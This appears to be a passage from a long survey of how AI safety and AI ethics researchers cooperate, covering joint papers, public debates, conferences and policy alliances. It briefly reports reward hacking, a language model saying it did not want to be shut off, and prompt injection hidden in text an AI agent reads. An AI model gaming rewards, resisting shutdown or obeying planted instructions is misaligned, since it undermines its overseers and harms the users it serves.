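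Carlini then wrote a first draft from his conversations with both teams, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in Asterisk in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The magazine had earlier published Brennan's reply to the TESCREAL argument.

Much of the essay depends on the term "strong AGI", which it uses for AI systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists the essay's eleven points of agreement.

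| Both teams agree | Differences that remain |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists | The *AI 2027* team thinks the change might start somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether developers can build it in the laboratory, or only through slow feedback from the real world |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much benchmark scores reveal about real work |
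| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | Whether those failures will probably end within ten years or last much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
| AI must not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons | The *AI 2027* team might allow this once developers can prove an AI safe |
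| Developers should be open about safety, accept outside audits and protect whistleblowers | None stated |
| Governments need the expertise to track AI | None stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| Very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would cause such progress |

The first two agreements are weaker than they look because they depend largely on the definition of strong AGI. Both teams can accept that AI is normal before strong AGI and abnormal after it, while disagreeing by decades about when strong AGI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Larsen, the *AI 2027* authors who signed the essay, gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

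The essay's timing also helped. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028, so he could hardly have agreed then that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues had made their forecasts two to four years later.

Although the two teams disagree about the long run, both expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast already looks too cautious, because by late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, in some cases with very little human help.

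As in FRI's project, the next few years offer few chances to find out who is right. A reader of the Asterisk essay asked in the comments what evidence within two or three years would most change each side's mind. The essay doesn't list any such evidence, but its authors said they were working together on metrics to show early which of the two futures is happening.

Narayanan and Kapoor have hinted at what would change their minds. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems succeed in repeatedly improving themselves. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, an EA Forum discussion, Narayanan also told an interviewer that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his evaluation. Such an assistant would be a better test than a benchmark, provided the teams agreed in advance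 on what counts as working.

### Whom the two teams represent

The *AI 2027* authors reasonably represent the more alarmed part of AI safety. *On different worldviews*, a commentator's blog post, calls their scenario fairly representative of a significant portion of the field. The authors don't write on behalf of effective altruism, though, and the joint essay doesn't mention longtermism or how a donor should choose between causes.

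Narayanan and Kapoor represent AI ethics less well. They wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book criticising AI hype, and Narayanan had joined Lazar in answering the extinction statement. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they say they have shifted away from writing about AI's present-day and near-term impacts, and they renamed their newsletter to reflect this. The joint essay is therefore mostly an agreement between two groups of forecasters.

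None of the eleven points concerns discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of data workers. AI ethics researchers would probably welcome the point on openness, since *Stochastic Parrots* had asked companies to disclose their training data. Many would object to the claim that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

The joint essay also leaves out a dispute that matters a great deal to both communities. The AI Futures Project attacked six theses, including that people can set "speculative" risks apart and give them lower priority, and that they shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. The dispute over these two theses is close to the argument over extinction warnings and present harms.

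### A definition that covers present and future harms

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) dealt with AI ethics much more directly in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They wrote it for FAccT, which met less than three months after the pause letter. Some of the 22 authors had clear links to EA or AI safety. Alan Chan had funding from Open Philanthropy and the Effective Ventures Foundation, another author had funding from Longview Philanthropy, and a third worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The authors don't say which camp they belong to, so it is hard to count how many came from each, but they present their work as continuing research on fairness and accountability.

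They had to overcome a quarrel about the word "agent". Many AI ethics researchers dislike it because it can make a company's product sound responsible for what the company did. AI safety researchers use it because they worry about systems that pursue goals in ways nobody intended. Chan and colleagues don't ask whether a system is an agent. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which increases with four characteristics:

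- underspecification: people give the system a goal but don't specify how to reach it
- directness of impact: the system affects the world without a person in between
- goal-directedness: it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead

For example, someone who writes a literature review with a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and take notes. A more agentic system would need only the topic. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but have little agency in this sense, because they follow a fixed procedure and affect only the product they are making.

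This definition applies to products already in use in 2023. YouTube, Meta and Spotify had deployed recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward. If the reward is long-term engagement, nobody tells the system how to keep users engaged, and it may do so by changing what they want or believe. An AI safety researcher would see this as a badly specified objective, and an AI ethics researcher would see a company manipulating its users for profit.

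Chan and colleagues borrow from the economic theory of principals and agents to keep responsibility with people. A principal delegates a task to an agent, whose incentives and information may differ from the principal's. The principal can still be responsible for what the agent does. Courts, for instance, can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Chan and colleagues agree with critics who say that talk of AI agency can hide exploited workers and careless designers. But they think people who rule out machine agency altogether won't notice when they are giving up their own agency.

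They apply the idea best to collective self-governance, a community's ability to decide how to run itself. They describe two ways to lose it. People may hand over so many decisions to AI that no human is in control, a standard worry in AI safety. Or AI may give a small "coding elite" of executives, investors and engineers control over everyone else, a standard worry in AI ethics. In both cases, competition encourages organisations to delegate important decisions to systems that few people understand or control.

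The paper also introduces a FAccT audience to harms the field had rarely studied. In one case of reward hacking, an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. In a study of language models, more reinforcement learning made a model more likely to say it wanted wealth or did not want its operator to shut it off. Chan and colleagues caution that expressing such a goal is different from pursuing it.

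They also draw their remedies from both fields. They recommend datasheets and model cards, forms of documentation that Gebru and Mitchell helped develop, alongside limits on computing power and Tetlock's work on forecasting. They suggest that regulators could keep systems above a certain level of agency out of areas such as health care, finance and criminal justice.

One objection was that anticipating more powerful AI makes it seem inevitable and excuses the people building it. Chan and colleagues reply that someone can campaign to ban a technology while studying how to reduce the damage if the campaign fails. That is reasonable, although companies may cite the research as evidence that they can manage the risks.

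A weakness of the paper is that agency explains some of its examples better than others. Chan and colleagues mention a rent-setting algorithm that may have raised housing costs across the United States, and concede that many harms of this kind don't come from systems trained to act over long periods. A simple program can do widespread damage if enough landlords use it. Chan and colleagues call for measures of agency so that researchers can test when it leads to harm, but until researchers do so, the link between agency and harm is a hypothesis.

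The paper does not discuss human extinction or how to divide money between present and future harms, which probably made it easier to write. A reader can accept the whole argument whether they think the distraction claim is true or false.

### Cambridge's work across the two fields

In the EA Forum discussion that Herbert started in September 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh named the paper on agentic systems as his favourite recent example of cooperation. He also mentioned his own papers with Stephen Cave, a Cambridge colleague who works on ethics and justice. In 2018 the two warned that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. In a 2019 comment for Nature Machine Intelligence, they argued that dividing people into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake.

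The AI race was a good subject for the two fields to write about together, because researchers in both can want less race rhetoric even if they disagree about the probability of extinction. A safety researcher can oppose the race because hurried developers take risks with powerful systems, and an ethics researcher can oppose it because governments use foreign rivals as a reason not to regulate companies at home.

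Ó hÉigeartaigh's other example was a project on the same subject by Haydn Belfield and Kerry McInerney, who represent the two communities better than the Asterisk authors do. Belfield worked at CSER and was the first Development Director of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CSER's *Haydn Belfield*). McInerney studies anti-Asian racism and AI, and has been a research fellow at AI Now (AI Now Institute's *Kerry McInerney*). Even JWS, who doubted that many critics would cooperate, called their collaboration extremely promising.

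LCFI's *Global Politics of AI*, the project's page at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, places it in two of the centre's programmes, one on AI's future risks and one on narratives and justice. It has three strands of research:

- how countries can cooperate on AI and avoid an arms race
- how colonial history shapes the AI industry, including its use of labour and natural resources
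- how AI moves across borders, for example in surveillance and border control

The clearest result is *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), an article that McInerney wrote alone. She argues that American talk of an AI arms race with China revives old racist fears. She followed news coverage in 2022 and 2023 and found that it often presented the race as a clash between two civilisations that could never cooperate. Americans had expressed similar fears about Japan's car industry in the 1980s. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation that supports the wider programme, also funded the article.

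The article has one author, but it draws on both fields, which is a useful kind of cooperation that would not show up in a count of co-authors. McInerney cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the dangers of an AI race, and Belfield's work with Christian Ruhl on how mistaken beliefs about enemy weapons led the United States to build nuclear arms it did not need. She also cites a 2015 letter from the Future of Life Institute against an AI arms race. She then discusses how race shapes the fear of falling behind, which those sources mostly leave out.

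The project also included public events. Belfield and McInerney both spoke on a panel about AI and geopolitics in Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Technomoral Conversations*. McInerney led a workshop in Imperial College London's *Responsible AI Lecture Series* where participants imagined different futures for international politics.

### Earlier proposals, and the surprising validator

Researchers had called for this sort of work before the dispute became so public. In 2018 Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed a reconciliation between "presentists" and "futurists". He thought a more important division was between people who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity and people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists could both belong to the second group and work together to change the norms of AI research or make systems behave as intended.

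In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone tried to replace the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with four separate questions: how advanced the technology is, how soon its effects will appear, how certain those effects are and how extreme they might be. A recommendation system that slowly changes people's politics, for instance, uses existing technology, but its effects may be uncertain and take decades to appear. Researchers who describe their work this way can find partners on one question even if they differ on the others. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a related case for cooperation on policy.

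Baum's proposal depends on shared motives, and events since 2020 have made it look optimistic. Gebru doesn't accept that the people who fund AI safety want to benefit society in any sense she would recognise. Prunkl and Whittlestone's approach requires less trust. It is close to that of Chan and colleagues, who later split the disputed label "agency" into several properties that researchers can examine one at a time.

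Bristow and colleagues were writing after the pause letter, when the hostility was obvious, and made five recommendations:

- build institutions that deal with both sets of concerns, for example through separate teams in a government department
- bring people from different fields together on shared projects, such as an open letter asking for legal protection for independent AI evaluators
- test disputed claims empirically where possible
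- be a "surprising validator"
- develop democratic ways for the public to influence AI, where appropriate

A surprising validator is someone who says that the other side is right about something, or that their own side is wrong. Bristow and colleagues think such people help because members of a group may keep quiet about their doubts if each believes nobody else shares them. Jack Clark and Andrew Critch were both surprising validators when they criticised people on their own side.

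In the Asterisk essay, each team concedes something to the other. One team, which wrote a story about superintelligence, accepts that AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. The other, two critics of AI hype, accepts that secret, rapid progress could be catastrophic. FRI's participants expected to learn most from people their own group trusted, so a concession from such a person should persuade the group more than the same argument from an opponent.

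But a validator has to keep the trust of their own side. If AI ethics researchers no longer see Narayanan and Kapoor as colleagues, the pair's agreement with the *AI 2027* team will look like one more alliance among people interested in AGI. Nobody seems to have measured how the joint essay affects readers' views of the two teams. A researcher could show some readers the essay and others the teams' separate publications, then ask how reasonable each team seemed.

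Being a surprising validator may also be risky. Bristow and colleagues received help from people in both camps but didn't name them because the topic was so sensitive. They also withheld several references, partly to protect individuals. One was for their example of someone in AI ethics admitting that recent AI progress is not all hype. Their examples from AI safety, including Critch, have public references. This difference may suggest that concessions are riskier in AI ethics, but there are too few cases to prove it.

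### Whom joint authorship selects

Joint papers come from people who were already willing to talk. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland had all debated someone from the other team, and Carlini met his co-authors at conferences and workshops they had chosen to attend. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at the same university. Finished papers are therefore weak evidence of how most people in the two communities would get on, especially as such papers are rare. They also can't show that writing together made anyone more cooperative, since nobody recorded the authors' views beforehand or counted declined invitations.

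Joint papers are selective in their topics as well as their authors. Each author can veto a sentence, so the most divisive subjects tend to be left out. This is a sensible way to finish a paper, and the remaining agreements may still be useful to a legislator, but a reader could mistake the omissions for agreement. The Asterisk authors reduce this risk by stating their differences beside most of their shared points.

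Some people reject bridge-building altogether. Bristow and colleagues see widespread goodwill between the two communities and believe these opponents are a minority, but they give no count. They also report that some people in AI ethics would cooperate if AI safety researchers acknowledged that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. A safety researcher could accept this without lowering any estimate of the danger. Neither the Asterisk essay nor the paper on agentic systems includes this acknowledgement, which might have brought in people who would not otherwise take part.

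## Joint panels, public debates and shared conferences

Speakers on a panel don't have to put their names to a shared text, so a panel or conference can bring together people who would never write a paper together. Organisers often hope that meeting in person will make opponents less hostile. Social psychologists have tested that idea on groups with far worse relations than AI safety and AI ethics researchers have.

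### What research on contact between groups predicts

The American psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice if four conditions hold:

- the groups have equal status in the situation
- they share a goal
- they have to cooperate to reach it
- authorities, law or custom support the contact

In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies in the main meta-analysis of whether contact between groups reduces prejudice. People with more contact were less prejudiced, with an average correlation of about −0.21, so contact accounted for about 4% of the variation in prejudice. The correlation was stronger, about −0.29, where organisers had designed the contact to meet Allport's conditions, but it also held without them.

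Most of these studies can't show that contact caused the difference, since tolerant people may be more likely to seek out contact. For a 2019 review, Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green looked for studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the effect at least a day later. They found only 27. Contact typically reduced prejudice in these studies, but the effects were much weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice, and none of the studies examined such prejudice among adults. They also noted that researchers had not systematically tested Allport's conditions.

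Salma Mousa's experiment in Iraq, published in 2020, raises another doubt, because contact improved relations within an amateur football league more than outside it. She randomly assigned Christians displaced by Islamic State to teams that were either all Christian or partly Muslim. Players with Muslim teammates were more likely to be training with Muslims six months later, but not much more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event.

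None of this research concerns rival groups of academics, and not all hostility between academics is prejudice. Gebru's objection to the influence of EA money, for instance, is an argument about power, and a friendly conversation with a grantmaker wouldn't answer it.

### Tegmark and Whittaker in Davos

On 22 January 2026 Max Tegmark and Meredith Whittaker spoke at a 45-minute World Economic Forum town hall on ethics in AI. Tegmark's institute published the pause letter, while Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, has dismissed the danger of extinction as a ghost story. The third speaker was Rachel Botsman, who writes about trust, and Mat Honan of MIT Technology Review moderated. According to Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026), which includes a transcript, Whittaker spoke for about 16 minutes, Tegmark for 13 and Botsman for 8.

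Tegmark and Whittaker agreed about corporate power. When Honan asked why discussion of AI safety had gone out of fashion, Whittaker answered that dealing with the problems would undermine many companies' business models. She also blamed lobbying and governments' desire to win an AI race. Tegmark called these "completely excellent points" and added that some of his MIT colleagues had stopped saying much about risks because they wanted big technology companies to renew their funding. This is close to Gebru's argument that funding shapes research, though Tegmark applied it to the companies rather than to the donors who fund AI safety.

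Tegmark also began with a present harm, the "AI girlfriend" chatbots that companies can legally sell to 12-year-olds, which he linked to suicides. He mentioned superintelligence only afterwards. When Whittaker criticised the industry's use of artists' work, he said she was making his point, and proposed a law requiring companies to declare their training data. The *Stochastic Parrots* team had asked for much the same in their reply to his institute's letter.

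The two talked past each other about remedies. Tegmark wanted regulators to approve AI products before sale, as they do with medicines, and insisted that this was not complicated. Whittaker saw a deeper problem in the industry's concentration. She described a "monoculture" of large language models, which exists because a few platforms had already collected the data and computing power to build them. Neither speaker discussed whether an approval system might leave that concentration in place, or even strengthen it if only large companies could afford the tests. When Tegmark said that regulation had not destroyed biotechnology, Whittaker turned to investment, replying that the biotechnology industry was struggling now and describing a cancer research company that couldn't raise money because investors preferred chatbots.

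No one checked the facts either. Tegmark said that thalidomide had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, and that the outrage had helped create the Food and Drug Administration. The true history would have supported his argument better, because the agency had already existed for decades and its refusal to approve the drug is why thalidomide harmed few babies in the United States.

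Whittaker devoted most of her last answer to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent that plans a birthday party might need access to the user's calendar, credit card, browser and Signal messages. It can read messages directly from the screen, so Signal's encryption no longer protects them. An attacker can also hide instructions in a text the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. She called this an "existential threat" to Signal and said she would shut the service down rather than run it without integrity.

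Tegmark had said earlier that a regulator should refuse to let AI systems repeatedly improve themselves without human oversight. So both speakers wanted limits on what AI does unsupervised, but the session ended right after Whittaker's answer, before Tegmark could respond. Nobody asked either of them how likely extinction was.

Whittaker also mentioned that Signal was working "with Max and some folks" on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code does what it should. She probably meant Tegmark. If so, the two were already cooperating on a practical project, which may be better evidence of their relations than anything else in the session.

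The organisers polled the audience on how much they trusted AI in their daily lives. About 39% chose "rather don't trust" and 32% "rather trust", with 8% at each extreme. Botsman objected that trust means little unless people say what they are trusting AI to do. The poll also had little to do with what Tegmark and Whittaker disagreed about, and there was no second vote to show whether either speaker changed anyone's mind.

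### The Munk Debate

The organisers of the Munk Debate in Toronto did hold votes before and after it. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, four AI experts debated before a sold-out hall on 22 June 2023 whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute.

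The opponents in the debate were not AI ethics researchers. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Melanie Mitchell studies how people and machines form concepts and analogies. At least one online commentator on the debate confused her with Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*.

Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and less time for a rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. Bengio and Tegmark argued for almost the same position. Bengio said that he used to think superhuman AI was a long way off, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind. Tegmark argued that because nobody could rule out the danger, people should be humble and take precautions.

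Their opponents held quite different views. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible, though important parts were still missing. He expected engineers to make it docile and thought nobody would be stupid enough to build something they couldn't control. Melanie Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time and called the fears ungrounded speculation. She also argued that these fears took attention away from the real risks, so the audience did hear the distraction claim, but from someone outside AI ethics.

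LeCun's case for safety relied on developers' good sense, which was an important concession. He and Bengio could agree that people might one day be able to build a dangerous system but disagree about whether anyone would. The audience, however, could vote only for or against the motion.

| Vote | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| On screen in the hall at the end | 61% | 39% |
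| Official result | 64% | 36% |

The on-screen figures are unreliable because the voting system failed and the organisers asked for final votes by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing to the opponents, and the official percentages in the table are the opening vote adjusted by that swing. The swing decides who wins, so LeCun and Melanie Mitchell won even though most voters still disagreed with them.

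The votes don't support the claim in a Munk Debates news item (2023) that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, because they measure only the net change. The swing would be 3 points if 3% had moved to the opponents and nobody had moved away, or if 20% had moved to them and 17% had moved away. The second could have happened, since 92% had said at the start that they might change their minds. The swing could also reflect who happened to answer the email. The speakers didn't explain "existential" until well into the debate, so some people may have based their first vote on a general unease about AI.

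The organisers of a Harvard event in March 2026 avoided some of these problems. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) describe giving attendees the same survey before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked attendees about the probability of an AI catastrophe, their confidence in their estimates and how high a priority the problem should be. Kestin and Soares matched the two sets of answers for 89 people, which let them count how many moved in each direction. But they had a stake in the result, since Soares was measuring the effect of his own book, and they did not ask what attendees thought of the people who disagreed with them.

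### Three skeptics in Montreal

A conversation a few months after the Munk Debate produced more concessions. In September 2023 a member of the AI safety community met Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, researchers affiliated with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They had co-written *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that summer, and the interviewer wanted to understand why they objected so strongly to the open letters. The three sympathised with AI ethicists in many ways but did not consider themselves ethicists. The conversation was private, so they had no audience to impress, and the interviewer was mainly there to listen.

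They turned out to support research on existential risk. They objected to making it a global priority like climate change, with governments spending huge sums and writing regulations around it. Richards said he would have supported the Center for AI Safety's statement if it had called extinction "something that researchers need to consider". That wording is much weaker, and the Center might not have thought it worth publishing. Still, someone who read only the essay's title would probably not have guessed that Richards could have supported any such statement.

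Richards also gave an unusually concrete version of the distraction claim. He said politicians remember only a few things from a meeting, so if one of them is extinction, it displaces something like a warning not to use biased models in mortgage calculations. A researcher could test this by briefing legislators' staff with and without a mention of extinction, then asking a week later what they remembered. The three also worried that warnings about future models make existing ones sound nearly human, so companies use them for work they can't do.

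None of the three wanted to predict when transformative AI would arrive. Richards compared surveys of expert opinion to a poll of palaeontologists about the colour of a long-extinct dinosaur. If almost no evidence exists, the average of their guesses looks scientific but is uninformative. This is a good argument against false precision, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend, because spending nothing also implies a judgment about the risk.

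The interviewer then asked whether, by the same reasoning, people should deal with the present harms of climate change and ignore future ones. They said no, because scientists understand the effects of emissions far better than the effects of future AI, and because everyone knows that emissions have to fall, whereas experts disagree about whether even a pause would make AI safer. Richards thought AI was roughly where climate science had been in the 1970s. He said he would make AI safety a priority if the situation came to resemble climate science around 2000.

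He came close to naming what would change his mind, but he didn't say what the equivalent evidence would be for AI. The huge progress in AI since 2023 may have weakened his expectation that it would develop slowly, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to reduce the risk, which was the other half of his comparison.

Both sides criticised people they were broadly sympathetic to. The three researchers thought that people in AI ethics had often been unwilling to admit when models gained new abilities. Sridhar had seen people argue that an AI with its own goals would be dangerous and then switch to the danger of an organisation using AI. The interviewer accepted that AI safety advocates should define their scenarios at the start and mention the limits of current models when warning about future ones. The only public account of the meeting is the interviewer's, and it doesn't record whether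 the three researchers changed their opinion of AI safety.

### The IASEAI conferences

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) wants to bring the two fields together regularly. It grew out of a steering committee that Stuart Russell chaired from May 2024, and it became a non-profit that November, according to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates. It held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. The event was free but invitation-only, and people had to submit a statement of interest or propose a talk or poster to be invited, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The table sorts the main speakers listed by ICT4Peace, which took part, but only roughly, since some of them work on both kinds of problem.

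| Speaker | Background | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | AI safety | AI for science, and the risks of autonomous agents |
| Anca Dragan | AI safety | Safety on the way to AGI |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI safety | What it means for AI to understand |
| Max Tegmark | AI safety | Red lines against existential threats |
| Stuart Russell | AI safety | Closing statement |
| Margaret Mitchell | AI ethics | How to develop ethical AI |
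| Kate Crawford | AI ethics | AI's environmental and social costs |
| Maria Ressa | Journalism | AI and the media |
| Joseph Stiglitz | Economics | Economic risks |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | United Nations | Global governance |

Safety speakers outnumbered ethics speakers at the conference by five to two. But the main speakers included Margaret Mitchell, who had co-signed the reply to the pause letter less than two years earlier, and Max Tegmark.

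They also came close to agreeing. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's report, quotes Mitchell as saying that "fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed". Bengio and Tegmark argued for "tool AI", tightly constrained systems that help people, instead of AGI. Gebru and Torres had likewise asked for well-scoped systems in their TESCREAL paper. This may be the most useful agreement at any of the four events, because it concerns what companies should build. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* also describes Hinton, Dragan and Mitchell as sharing a sense of urgency.

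Toby Ord, a prominent effective altruist, also spoke, arguing on the final panel that even unlikely risks deserve serious attention if they could be catastrophic. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Gyevnár's co-author, moderated the panel.

The programme mixed the communities more in the main hall than elsewhere. ICT4Peace lists specialised tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment, interpretability and controlling real systems, most of which are typical safety subjects. SCTY's author met much of the ethics research in the poster session. One poster was about the risk that projects to make AI more diverse could become a kind of digital colonialism if they ignored consent, and another was about whose values should guide AI when cultures differ. This looks partly like the compartmentalized coexistence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe, though strangers may find it easier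 to talk at a poster session than in a lecture hall.

The second conference gave much more time to governance and was probably larger. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to UNESCO House in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 and included a full-day workshop on governance, according to an advance announcement by Werner (2026), *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes one session, on human values and social norms. Its speakers covered trends in AI governance and two indexes, one on AI and democratic values and the other on AI and human rights. Judging by their subjects, none of them came from technical AI safety. One session may not represent the whole programme, but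 a conference can invite both communities and still put them in separate sessions.

Nobody seems to have evaluated either conference. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the first ended with a ten-point call to action. This shows that the organisers could produce a shared list of demands, but not whether anyone left with a better opinion of the other field.

### How well the events met the conditions for contact

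| Event | Equal status | Shared goal | Institutional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos town hall | Yes, with similar speaking time | Stricter control of companies, but no joint task | A host for 45 minutes |
| Munk Debate | Yes, with equal time | None, since only one side could win | A host that wanted a contest |
| Montreal discussions | Roughly | Understanding the disagreement | None |
| IASEAI conferences | Doubtful | Safe and ethical AI | A permanent association, with OECD and UNESCO venues |

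The Munk Debate had the least chance of improving relations, because Allport's conditions require cooperation and a debate rewards people for making opponents look wrong. The Montreal meeting came closer to cooperation, but it involved four people and had no institution to arrange another. IASEAI has the best prospects because it meets every year and gives people time to talk outside the sessions.

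The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is weakest on giving the two camps equal status. Its president, Russell, belongs to AI safety, and so does a significant funder, the Future of Life Institute, which reports grants to the association of $1.85 million for general support (Future of Life Institute, 2025) and $1.95 million (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Ethics researchers who distrusted the pause letter might feel like guests of the institute that published it. The association has tried to broaden its membership. Its affiliates include Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and CDAC Network's director chairs a working group on transparency and the "right to know".

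Friendly contact between unequal groups can also have a drawback. In experiments that Tamar Saguy and colleagues published in 2009, members of a less powerful group who talked with a more powerful one about what they had in common came to expect fairer treatment, but the more powerful group then divided resources no more fairly than before. If the same happened at a conference, ethics researchers might become less critical of AI safety without gaining more influence over money or policy. This is speculative, since the AI conferences are very different from a laboratory experiment, but it is a reason to measure influence as well as goodwill.

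A panel at the University of Toronto shows how much easier the conversation is among people who don't start out as opponents. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics during panel discussion* describes Sheila McIlraith, Roger Grosse and Sedef Kocak discussing rogue AI, bias in training data and media portrayals of AI, with the philosopher Karina Vold as moderator. McIlraith wanted AI to promote human flourishing. Grosse traced worries about existential risk to philosophy rather than science fiction, and said that developers' "Trust us" was no basis for policy. Because the panelists didn't have to defend opposing sides, there was little hostility to reduce, and nobody measured the panel's effects.

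The best evidence that the speakers themselves changed is that the Montreal researchers and their interviewer made specific concessions, and that Whittaker and Tegmark may be working together on Signal's code. It is hard to credit the meetings for all of this, because panels, like joint papers, attract people who are already willing to talk.

Joint events might reduce hostility even among people who only watch them. In 1997 Stephen Wright and colleagues proposed that people become less prejudiced just by knowing that someone in their own group has a friend in the other group. An ethics researcher who watched Tegmark and Whittaker agree might think a little better of AI safety. Neither the Davos poll nor the Munk vote can show whether this happened, because someone could leave the Munk Debate both more worried about extinction and more contemptuous of the skeptics.

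There is no evidence about the wider communities. Roytburg and Miller addressed their study of co-authorship to IASEAI's members and recommended shared research programmes and venues. Their figures could serve as a baseline. If more people apply to the conference than the venue can hold, IASEAI could allocate some places by lottery, then survey the winners and losers a year later to find out whether the conference itself changes anything. The survey should ask how they regard researchers in the other field whom they have never met, since Mousa found with football players that attitudes towards such strangers can stay the same even when people get on well with their teammates.

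## Alliances on AI policy without agreement on risk

Two groups can back the same bill for different reasons and go on distrusting each other, so lawmaking doesn't require the change in attitudes between the two fields that panel organisers hope for. Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how people in legal disputes agree on the outcome of a case, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, but leave the underlying principle open. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both support a speed limit, though they may never agree on what makes an act wrong.

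Sunstein (2007) noted in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that people can also agree on an abstract phrase, such as freedom of speech, and disagree about what it requires. Similarly, almost everyone supports "responsible AI", but people disagree about the specific rules it should involve.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, recommending such agreements when a dispute is unlikely to be settled soon and a practical problem is urgent. The dispute over extinction seems to meet the first condition, since eight weeks of argument barely moved the participants in FRI's project. Stix and Maas suggested four subjects for cooperation: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, military uses of AI, disinformation, and tools that let companies or governments shape what people see and believe. Someone worried about present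 harms might oppose such tools because of surveillance and manipulation, while a longtermist might fear that one generation could use them to impose its values on all later ones.

They also gave historical examples. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s kept to agreed policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers feuded publicly in 2003, which left outsiders with a caricature of the field.

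Stix and Maas saw three dangers in such alliances. Partners who never discuss their reasons don't know where their agreement ends, so it may break down suddenly. A quick agreement may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. And if the wording is careless, the partners may share only a principle too vague to commit them to anything.

### General-purpose AI in Europe

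The two sides had cooperated in Brussels before the pause letter. In October 2022, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, wrote to the European Parliament with eight civil liberties groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights. In *Call for better protections of people affected at the source of the AI value chain* (2022), they asked for the EU's AI Act to put duties on the companies that develop general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as GPT-3 that people can adapt to many tasks, as well as on those that use it. The signatories gave extremist content, anti-Muslim bias, encouragement of self-harm and leaked personal data as examples of harm, and didn't mention extinction.

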